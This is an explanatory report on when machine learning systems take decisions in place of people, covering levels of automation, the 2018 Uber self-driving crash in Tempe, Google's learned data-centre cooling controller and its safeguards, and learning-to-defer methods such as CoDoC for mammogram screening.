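# When machine learning systems take decisions in place of people

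## Who decides: terms and background

Machine learning systems are computer programs that derive their rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many organisations use them to advise people, and some now let them make decisions that people used to make. The handover can be a physical act. In Uber's test cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, in early 2018, the operator in the driver's seat pulled up a red knob on the centre console and pushed a silver button behind it. The software then did all the driving, including lane changes and traffic lights, along a route that Uber had mapped beforehand. The operator stayed in the seat, with orders to watch the road, keep hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency. These details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*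 (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a death on that route.

Such an arrangement raises the question of when people can trust a system once they have stepped back. Someone must also decide which decisions the system takes and which people take, and how to enforce that division. Uber used software limits and staff rules; elsewhere legislators, regulators and hospitals have used other means.

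### Terms

*Decision authority* is the power to decide what happens in a given case. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide, whether or not the holder's judgement determines the outcome. *Real authority* is effective control over the outcome, held by whoever's judgement determines it. A doctor who signs every recommendation from a program without reading it keeps formal authority but gives up real authority.

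A person is *in the loop* when nothing happens until they approve it, *on the loop* when the system acts while they watch and can step in, and *out of the loop* when they learn of a decision afterwards, if at all. The Uber operator was on the loop. In *deferral*, the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. In *escalation*, a case goes to a person because it meets a condition set beforehand, such as a payment above a certain sum. In an *override*, a person replaces the system's decision with another.

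Errors come in two kinds, which rarely do equal harm. Suppose a clinic uses a program to screen 1,000 patients for diabetes, and 100 of them have the disease. The program flags 150 patients, of whom 90 are ill. The other 60, who are healthy, are *false positives*. The 10 ill patients it misses are *false negatives*.

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the program gives each of 50 patients an 80 per cent chance of having diabetes, about 40 of them should turn out to have it. A well-calibrated program can still make many errors, but its figures help the clinic see which answers to check again. *Variability* is how much the quality of decisions differs from its average across cases, repeated runs or time. Two programs may each make 70 errors, but one may make nearly all of them in a single week. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept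 a machine's output without enough checking.

### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

Engineers argued about what to hand over to machines long before machine learning. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that contained eleven statements about what people or machines do better. According to the report, people are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and reasoning from particular cases to general rules, while machines are faster, stronger and better at repetition and calculation. Readers took from this the simple rule that each task should go to whichever performs it better.

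Fitts and his co-authors themselves warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do, and learning systems now recognise patterns very well. Because critics often call the list outdated, researchers asked 249 engineering students to reassess all eleven statements for *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*. A bigger problem than the list's age is that a list of this sort treats a task as something handed over entirely to a person or a machine, while most real arrangements lie somewhere in between.

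*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles, sets out a ten-level scale between full human control and full computer control. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job. At the next few levels, the computer offers options, then narrows them, then suggests one. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its choice once the person approves, which puts the person "in the loop". At the sixth, it gives the person time to stop it, which puts the person "on the loop". From the seventh level up, the computer acts and the person finds out afterwards, though near the top the computer's program determines whether the person is told at all.

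A single number is still too coarse to describe most systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The clinic's program might do all of the analysis and none of the acting, since a doctor still writes the prescription. In the Uber car, the software performed all four functions, with one important exception in emergencies.

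Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes what people do rather than just reducing their work. Their scheme describes a design better than it predicts what its operators will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this type may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions do not match real-life observations well.

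### What automation leaves to the operator

The most influential account of how automation changes the human's job, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates the four-function model. It draws mainly on industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. That work is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

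The designer's decision to automate a process makes it harder for an operator to take over. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary day does. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching the system may now be a beginner. The operator also lacks a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get that sense, but a supervisor who must step in at once has no time to do so. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, which their successors would never acquire.

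Watching is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller may even hide a fault by compensating for it until the process can no longer be saved.

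Even an attentive person has little basis for choosing which of the computer's decisions to reject if a company installed it because human judgement was not good enough for the job. The person can at most ask whether a decision looks acceptable, and Bainbridge called this supervision "an impossible task".

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may require the largest investment in training. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

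Much of this is reasoning supported by scattered studies, and the paper contains no measurement of how fast skill fades in a given job. The half-hour limit comes from tasks in which almost nothing happened, so it applies less clearly to a doctor working through one case after another than to someone watching a quiet control panel or an empty road at night.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

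| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down at the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | The label becomes "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other"; the software plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
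| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | The software disengages | Takes the wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software mishandled their data. Each time it relabeled the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

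Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake that hard just to reduce the impact. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variants of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

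In effect Uber had accepted more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives, and relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. She was in no position to do so, because her phone was streaming a television show and she had spent 34 per cent of the car's moving time looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash. During the one second in which the software held back, nobody had real authority over the car, although the operator had formal authority.

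The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the drop in attention that occurs when people monitor a mostly reliable machine. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its managers rarely looked at the cabin video.

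The crash illustrates Bainbridge's point about attention well but her point about skill poorly. The investigators ruled out the operator's experience as a factor, and she had completed this route 73 times with the software in control. Watching television also broke the rules, which is worse than letting her mind wander. Still, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so the problem was not limited to one employee.

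The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. It also uses researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails. People who have formal authority but lack the means to use it are especially at risk of this.

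When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it improved the human check and made the car depend on it less. It put a second person back in the car and added a camera that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the braking delay, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and kept to 25 mph or less. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

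### Which decisions to hand over

In the rest of this report, trust requires two conditions. First, handing a class of decisions to the system must lead to losses no greater than those from the available alternative, including rare large losses. Second, failures must be noticed in time for someone to correct them. The available alternative is whatever would happen otherwise, which could be a decision by a careful specialist or a six-month wait.

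Who should decide depends on how much harm the errors do as well as how many there are. Suppose that at the clinic a false positive, which leads to an unneeded test, does 1 unit of harm, and a false negative, which lets the disease advance, does 20. The program's 60 false positives and 10 false negatives then do 60 + 200 = 260 units of harm. Suppose also that the clinic's doctors, working without the program, wrongly flag 100 healthy patients and miss 5 ill ones. They make 105 errors to the program's 70 but do only 100 + 100 = 200 units of harm, so the clinic should keep its doctors. If the program also had a failure that struck one patient in 10,000 and did 5,000 units of harm, it would add an average of 500 units per 1,000 patients. That is more than all the program's ordinary errors together, and a trial with 1,000 patients would miss the failure about nine times in ten.

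*When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016) plots decisions on a chart. The horizontal axis is predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best current systems perform, and the vertical axis is the cost per error. An upward-sloping line, the automation frontier, separates decisions that suit machines from those that suit people. The higher the cost of an error, the more predictable a problem must be to suit a machine. High-frequency trading is only slightly predictable, but it falls on the machine's side because each error loses little money. Predicting diabetes fell on the human side in 2016 because the best systems still made too many costly errors, both false positives and false negatives. Better data move problems towards automation, while heavier regulation moves them back by raising the cost of an error.

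The map is useful for sorting candidates and explains why accuracy figures alone mislead. But it uses a single cost per error for each problem, so it doesn't distinguish a needless test from a missed disease. It also measures predictability by comparing a machine with chance, although the choice is usually between a machine and a person, and Dhar notes that people do no better than chance at long-term investing. He placed driverless cars among the most predictable problems because he considered the physics of driving well understood. Uber's cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but the software failed when a person with a bicycle was in a place where its designers had not provided for one. Dhar warned about such "edge cases", situations that a machine encounters for the first time, but a position on the map is an average and does not show them.

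The map also leaves out the supervisor. Research on how people work with machines has produced a stricter answer that starts with the supervisor. Under that answer, a system should take over a decision in high-stakes or safety-critical work only if it is significantly better at it than a proficient person. The danger is a machine that works well enough for people to stop checking it but still fails often enough to hurt someone. People stay alert when a machine fails often, and one that hardly ever fails does little harm even unchecked, which is why drivers don't supervise an automatic gearbox. Users of AI coding agents have similarly moved from approving each action to approving actions automatically.

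The demand for a clear margin makes sense if the clinic leaves the human check out of its calculation. Suppose it adopts the program expecting a doctor to catch 8 of the 10 cases the program misses. The other 2 go untreated, for a loss of 40 units. If the doctor gradually comes to accept the program's output without reading it, all 10 go untreated and the loss rises to 200, although the program has not changed. On this view, the clinic should judge the program as if it worked alone.

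When no system is good enough to make a whole decision, designers can split the decision, give the machine the parts it does much better than people, and leave people real work on the rest. They can also use an obviously mediocre tool as an aid, because people do not rely on it. This second option becomes riskier as the tool improves, because without anyone noticing, it may become good enough for people to rely on but not good enough to decide alone.

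This better-than-human condition is stricter than the comparison of losses. It would exclude a system only slightly better than the people it replaces, even where those people are scarce and the alternative is no decision at all. It also requires someone to establish that a system has met the standard. In 2018 nobody outside Uber had that job. The NTSB found that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests of automated vehicles, and the federal regulator only encouraged developers to submit a safety self-assessment, which it did not evaluate.

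## Google's data centres: engineers let a learned controller run the cooling

In 2018, Google gave a learned controller direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. Google owned the plants and employed the people who ran them, so its own engineers and operators decided how much authority to give the controller.

The servers in a data centre turn electricity into heat, and pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry it away. Operators control this equipment with *setpoints*, which are target values such as the temperature of the chilled water. They have to keep the servers cool enough to run safely without wasting energy on extra cooling.

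### From advice to control

The first version, built by Google and DeepMind, its AI research company, only gave advice. Evans and Gao (2016) described it in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* and gave three reasons why written rules and human intuition fell short: the machines affect each other in complicated ways, nobody can write a rule for every combination of weather and load, and each data centre has a different design.

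The system used *ensembles*, groups of neural networks that learn the same task and whose predictions are combined. One ensemble predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two more predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended setting would keep the plant within its limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and applied them by hand.

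The team tested the system at a working data centre by switching the recommendations on and off. With them on, the site used 40 per cent less energy for cooling. The overhead in its PUE, the part of the ratio above 1, fell by 15 per cent. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, a cut of that size would lower the PUE to 1.17. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics later faulted the 40 per cent claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

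The move to direct control began with a request from the operators. According to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the recommendations had taught the operators useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but took too much effort and supervision to apply. The operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

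In the 2018 version, the software applied its own settings and the operators moved to supervising it. They kept formal authority over the plant and could take back control at any time. The software had real authority over the settings, within safety limits that the operators defined.

### One control cycle

The controller repeated the same cycle every five minutes:

1. Thousands of sensors sent a snapshot of the cooling system to Google's cloud.
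2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded combinations that would break the operators' safety limits, along with those in which it had low confidence.
4. From the rest, it selected the combination with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data centre.
5. The local control system checked the settings against its own limits and then applied them.

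Google's account does not give the formula for confidence, but a later controller with a similar core algorithm shows how such a test can work. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used ten networks with the same design and different random starting points. The networks tend to agree about situations that are common in their training data and to disagree about rare ones. The controller therefore treats the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. If μ is the average prediction for a sensor reading, σ the standard deviation of the ten predictions and u the upper limit, a setting passes only if

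μ + σ ≤ u.

Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F. A setting with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a spread of 0.5 passes, because the sum is 44.7. A setting with a prediction of 43.8°F and a spread of 1.5 fails, because the sum is 45.3, even though the predicted water is colder. The controller usually penalises uncertainty in predicted energy use in the same way. In 5 per cent of cycles it does the opposite and favours promising settings with uncertain predictions, to collect data on them.

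This test catches an error only when the networks' predictions differ. If a faulty sensor has corrupted the data for all ten, they may all make the same wrong prediction, so the controller needs other protection as well.

### The safeguards and their cost

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, each of which covers a different way for the controller to fail.

| Safeguard | Failure it guards against |
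|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | The software acts on a prediction that has little data behind it |
| Checks in the cloud and at the plant | One set of limits is wrong or incomplete and lets a harmful setting through |
| Continuous monitoring | The plant crosses a limit even though the settings passed both checks |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | A violation continues until a person notices it |
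| Smooth transfer of control | A sudden change of settings disturbs the plant |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | The two lose contact and the plant runs on old instructions |
| Rule-based control as a backup | Nothing is left to run the cooling once the software is off |
| Human override | Something goes wrong that no automatic check covers |

If the controller broke a limit, software responded first, and the plant's older rules could take over. This didn't require a person to step in, unlike in the Uber car, where the operator had to take the wheel. Bainbridge had called for this kind of automatic response to failures that happen too fast for people to handle.

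The human override was less useful for judging individual settings. *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (Structured Cabling News, 2018) describes a tornado watch at a Google site in the Midwest, during which the controller changed the plant's settings in a way that the operators found counterintuitive. Closer study showed that the change saved energy in those conditions. An operator who rejected every setting that looked odd would have lost some of the savings that justified the system.

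The limits also reduced the energy savings. Google's engineers confined the controller to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, and acknowledged the trade-off. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured but did not publish an estimate of the savings lost. The loss cannot be estimated from the gap between the 40 per cent figure of 2016 and the lower figures of 2018, because the two used different baselines.

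In the 2018 figures, energy used per unit of cooling was 12 per cent lower at launch than before AI control, and about 30 per cent lower nine months later. Gamble and Gao attributed the gain to extra training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over those months. One operator said the controller had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

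A comparison with the past can also reflect changes in weather, load or equipment. Google did not report how often the controller broke a limit, the backup took over or operators intervened. The published evidence is therefore much stronger on average savings than on rare failures.

### A fairer test in commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane ran a better-controlled trial at two sites. One was a chiller plant that served several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Their controller used *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward from the results of those it takes. Here the reward was lower energy use.

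At each site, the controller and Trane's rule-based system ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The team ignored the first two hours after each switch so that one system's effects would not carry over into the other's results. It then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so the gain over an ordinary plant might be larger. The savings were greater in cool weather and at low loads, when the equipment had capacity to spare.

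Low prediction error was a poor guide to whether the controller was ready. The historical data came from rules that often chose the same settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and ignored the settings. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing settings. The team found the fault by changing one setting in a recorded case, such as the number of chillers running, and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers would expect. A score built from many such tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

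Writing the limits was also hard. Facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. It could guarantee the limits on settings because it chose the settings itself, but it could not guarantee the limits on sensor readings, which also depended on the weather and on how the plant responded.

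Some of the resulting limits conflicted, and when they left the controller with no permitted setting, control went back to the rules. At other times, Trane's own rules took actions that the controller would also have taken if its limits had allowed them. The team worked with Trane to loosen those limits. In Luo and colleagues' published site results, the controller kept sensor readings within limits most of the time, about as often as the rules did.

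The controller was easier to turn off than to turn on. It could start only after an operator at the plant flipped a switch. It disengaged automatically if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce a setting. Staff on either side could also turn it off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and it then stayed off until Trane switched it back on.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The survey does not classify Google's data-centre controller as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is. However, Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to Google's.

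### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

Learned control has since spread to other large operators. In *The intelligent loop* (2025), Talib reports that Google's system was still in use that year and that a controller based on reinforcement learning cut costs by 11 to 15 per cent at Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that learns in a physical simulation, where mistakes cannot overheat real servers. In one pilot region, the controller cut supply-fan energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent.

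Zhan et al. (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on a data centre's past records. In 2,000 hours of experiments at a large working site, it saved 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit. But 2,000 hours is less than three months, and a failure that happens once a year on average would not occur in about four out of five trials of that length.

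Most data-centre operators remain cautious about letting AI control equipment. Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, asked operators in its *Global Data Center Survey 2026* which decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI system. While 71 per cent would let it analyse sensor data or rank alarms, 31 per cent would let it control equipment settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35 per cent in 2025. The institute adds that companies with experience of such systems rarely share results because they fear losing an advantage, so other operators have few public cases from which to judge the risk.

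### Why it was easy to step back

Meters and thermometers constantly monitor a cooling plant and show within minutes what a setting has done, in the same units operators use for their limits. Bad sensors make these readings less reliable, and Luo and colleagues found some that were stuck, drifting or reporting impossible values. Even so, many decisions about people produce no comparable reading, because the result appears months later or nobody learns what the other choice would have led to. Engineers could also switch the same plant to a different controller the next day, whereas some decisions cannot be undone.

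Cooling also changes slowly enough for the controller to act only every five minutes, and for the rule-based system to take over before much harm is done. This is less true of the newest data centres. Phaidra (2026), a company that makes AI controllers, says that large AI jobs can take thousands of chips from idle to full power within seconds, while conventional liquid-cooling controls respond three to five minutes late. Phaidra's controller monitors the chips' power use and starts to respond in under ten seconds, which is faster than a person watching the temperature could step in. In live tests it reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent compared with well-tuned conventional controls, and the cloud company CoreWeave is extending it across its liquid-cooled data centres.

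Google's third advantage was that it could fall back on rules that already worked and would not degrade with disuse. The people behind those rules may still forget how to run a plant. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) warns that AI tools may erode the skills of data-centre staff, as Bainbridge predicted for automated plants in general.

A learned controller that works well can also leave the older controls with less margin for sudden heat if they have to take over. Operators have traditionally overcooled AI clusters to provide that margin, but Phaidra says its steadier control lets them run warmer water and save energy. Talib asks whether a plant should depend on AI at all or always be able to run safely without it, even if less efficiently. To keep the second option, operators would have to test the older controls at the warmer settings.

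## Algorithms that choose which cases go to a person

Learned cooling controllers return control of the plant to fixed rules when they have no permitted setting left. Software that reads scans or screens bank applications can similarly hand over individual cases, deciding those it will probably get right and deferring the rest to a person. Software called a *router* determines who decides each case. Engineers write the router's objective and choose its data, but nobody approves its individual choices.

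### Chow's rule

The simplest router uses only the program's confidence. It follows a rule named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between how many errors a classifier makes and how many cases it declines to decide. A *classifier* is a program that assigns each case to a class, such as "cancer" or "no cancer".

Suppose that an error costs 1 unit and an abstention costs c. If the classifier gives its most likely class a probability of p, deciding costs 1 − p on average. It should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, which is the same as

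p < 1 − c.

If c, the penalty for abstaining as a fraction of the penalty for an error, is 0.15, the classifier decides only when it is at least 85 per cent confident. If c is 0.05, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. The rule works only if the classifier is well calibrated.

The larger weakness of Chow's rule is that it assigns the same penalty, c, to every abstention. In practice, somebody usually still has to decide the case and may get it wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a melanoma detection program that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. The rule sends those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patients would be better off with the program's uncertain answer.

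### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues proposed training the program on the errors of the whole system, including those the human makes on deferred cases. They called this *learning to defer*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the quantity to minimise as

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓₑ(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

Here x is the case, y the correct answer, h(x) the classifier's answer and m the human's. The router r(x) equals 0 when the classifier decides and 1 when the human does. The loss from the classifier's answer is ℓ, and the loss from the human's is ℓₑ. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so each case counts only the loss of whoever decided it. E is the average over all cases.

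If every error costs 1 and asking the human costs c(x), the classifier's expected loss is 1 minus its highest class probability. The human's is 1 minus the chance that the human is right, plus c(x). The best router therefore defers when

P(m = y | x) − c(x) > max P(y = k | x),

where the maximum runs over the classes k. In words, a case goes to the human when the human's chance of being right, less the cost of asking, exceeds the model's highest class probability.

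Take three cases with an asking cost of 0.05.

| Case | Machine confidence | Human accuracy | Human accuracy less asking cost | Learning to defer | Confidence threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Machine | Machine |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Human | Human |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Machine | Human |

Only the second case should go to the human. The threshold also sends the third, although the human is less likely than the machine to be right and consulting them adds to the loss. The expected loss over the three cases is 0.58 under learning to defer and 0.68 under the threshold. Leaving every case to the machine would give 0.63, so the threshold does worse here than never consulting the human.

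Chow's rule prescribes the threshold of 0.85 for a human who is right 90 per cent of the time on every case, since the expected loss from deferring is then 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The threshold fails here because this human is much less accurate on the third case. Madras and colleagues proved more generally that the older method is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's loss is the same on every case.

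The same comparison works when errors do unequal harm. Suppose, as in the diabetes clinic, that a false negative does 20 units of harm and a false positive does 1. If the program gives a patient a 10 per cent chance of having diabetes, clearing her does an expected 2 units of harm and flagging her does 0.9. The router should compare the lower figure, 0.9, with the expected harm from the doctor's decision plus the burden of asking the doctor.

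The rule can also reduce unfairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should defer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor. Madras and colleagues found that deferral could improve both accuracy and fairness, although they simulated the human decision-makers. But the rule doesn't ensure a good decision. In the third case the better decision-maker is still wrong 40 per cent of the time, and the rule doesn't include the option of ordering another test.

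### Training the router

Engineers do not know the probabilities in the rule, so they train a model on past cases to estimate them or to make the decision directly. Training a neural network means repeatedly making small changes to its internal numbers in whichever direction lowers the loss. The deferral loss gives no such direction. Each answer is right or wrong and each case is kept or deferred, so a small change usually leaves the loss unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that these jumps make direct minimisation computationally intractable for most types of model.

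Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the real one. They want it to be *consistent*, which means that minimising the surrogate also minimises the deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag built a consistent surrogate by treating "ask the human" as one more class. Their network has an output for each ordinary class and one for asking, and the outputs add up to 1. If q(y) is the output for the correct class and q(ask) the output for asking, the loss on one case is

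−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(ask).

The first part shrinks as the network puts more weight on the correct answer. The second part applies only when the human was right and shrinks as the network puts more weight on asking. At the minimum, each class's output is its true probability divided by 1 plus the human's chance of being right. The output for asking is the human's chance of being right divided by the same number.

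With two classes and no penalty for deferring to a person, the network's outputs for the second case in the table are 0.80/1.90 = 0.42 for the first class, 0.20/1.90 = 0.11 for the second class and 0.90/1.90 = 0.47 for deferring. The last is the highest, so the network defers. For the third case, the outputs are 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35 in the same order, so the network decides the case itself and chooses the first class.

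The guarantee holds for a network that can represent any pattern, which no real network can. Mozannar and Sontag show what may go wrong with a classifier that can only separate cases with a straight line. In their example, a human perfectly classifies the larger of two groups of cases. A classifier trained alone is fitted to reduce its average error over both groups and probably fits neither. If it is trained together with the router, the router can send the larger group to the human and the classifier can fit the smaller one well. A buyer who adds a router to a finished classifier loses this advantage.

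Later work has narrowed the gap between the theory and practical systems. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) gives a surrogate loss for restricted models that finds an error-free division of cases whenever one is possible with those models. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for a fixed consulting fee in addition to the penalty for the expert's errors. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers a choice among several experts, each with a known fee.

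### CoDoC: deferral in medical imaging

Hospitals often cannot retrain a diagnostic AI, because regulators or the manufacturer forbid changes to it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system designed for this situation. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and uses only the confidence score the AI gives each scan. A small deferral model either accepts the AI's answer or sends the scan to clinicians, who read it without the AI's help.

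The team trained CoDoC, the deferral model, on past cases for which it had the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. For patients with and without the disease, the team estimated how the AI's scores were distributed when the clinicians were right and when they were wrong. From these four distributions, CoDoC calculates how much better or worse the clinicians are likely to do than the AI at each score, and it defers to the clinicians where they are likely to do better. The designers set a number between 0 and 1 that determines how CoDoC weighs missed disease against false alarms.

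Disease is rare in screening, so few past cases help locate the scores at which CoDoC should defer. The British training set had 12,169 cases, of which 243 were cancers. With so few cancers, many cut-offs fit the records equally well but may perform differently on new patients. CoDoC smooths the estimated distributions, which leaves a single set of cut-offs.

The main test used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women at two screening centres in England. Doctors confirmed breast cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. In the table, *sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the arrangement flags, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

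| Arrangement | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7 | 92.8 |
| AI alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3 | 96.9 |

The combination beat both the AI and the normal human procedure. Dvijotham and colleagues summarise the result as 25 per cent fewer false positives than double reading and 66 per cent less work for clinicians, with equivalent detection of cancer. The specificities in the table imply a cut in false positives of only about 20 per cent.

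Results elsewhere were more mixed. On one American dataset, CoDoC raised sensitivity from the single reader's 50.0 per cent to 56.9 per cent at similar specificity. On a second dataset, with a different diagnostic AI, its specificity was 90.9 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for the readers. But that test set included only about 30 cancers, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

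The team also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from Bangladesh. CoDoC cut false positives by 5 to 15 per cent with three of them. For the other two, the team showed that no deferral strategy based on confidence scores could have significantly improved the results. Even with an accurate AI and a competent clinician, therefore, this kind of deferral works only if the AI's score helps to identify the cases in which the clinician would do better.

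All these tests were retrospective. When CoDoC "deferred" a mammogram, the researchers looked up what the readers had said about it years earlier, when they were reading every scan. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical. Only trials in working screening programmes can show whether radiologists read scans as well when an algorithm selects which ones they see.

### What the router cannot see

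A program and a doctor may both be well calibrated and still form a poor team. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to calibration when software, called a router, assigns each case to a human or a machine. Whichever one decides remains as well calibrated as before, so the team's performance then depends on how well the router assigns cases. The router achieves the lowest possible loss only if its estimates are fine enough to separate the cases the human would decide better from those the machine would.

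This requirement is harder to meet the more detailed the human's expertise is. A router that tracked every detail of a specialist's skill would contain much of what the specialist knows, and the hospital might no longer need the specialist for those cases.

The router also cannot use information that only the human has, although such information is often the reason for asking the human. Suppose a program is right about 80 per cent of a certain kind of scan, and a doctor also knows each patient's history. For half of the patients the history is informative and she is right 98 per cent of the time, while for the other half it is misleading and she is right 58 per cent of the time. The router has only the scan, and her average on these scans is 78 per cent, so it leaves every case to the program and the team is right 80 per cent of the time. A router that also had the histories would send the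 first half to the doctor and raise the team's accuracy to 89 per cent, a gain that extra training on scans cannot produce.

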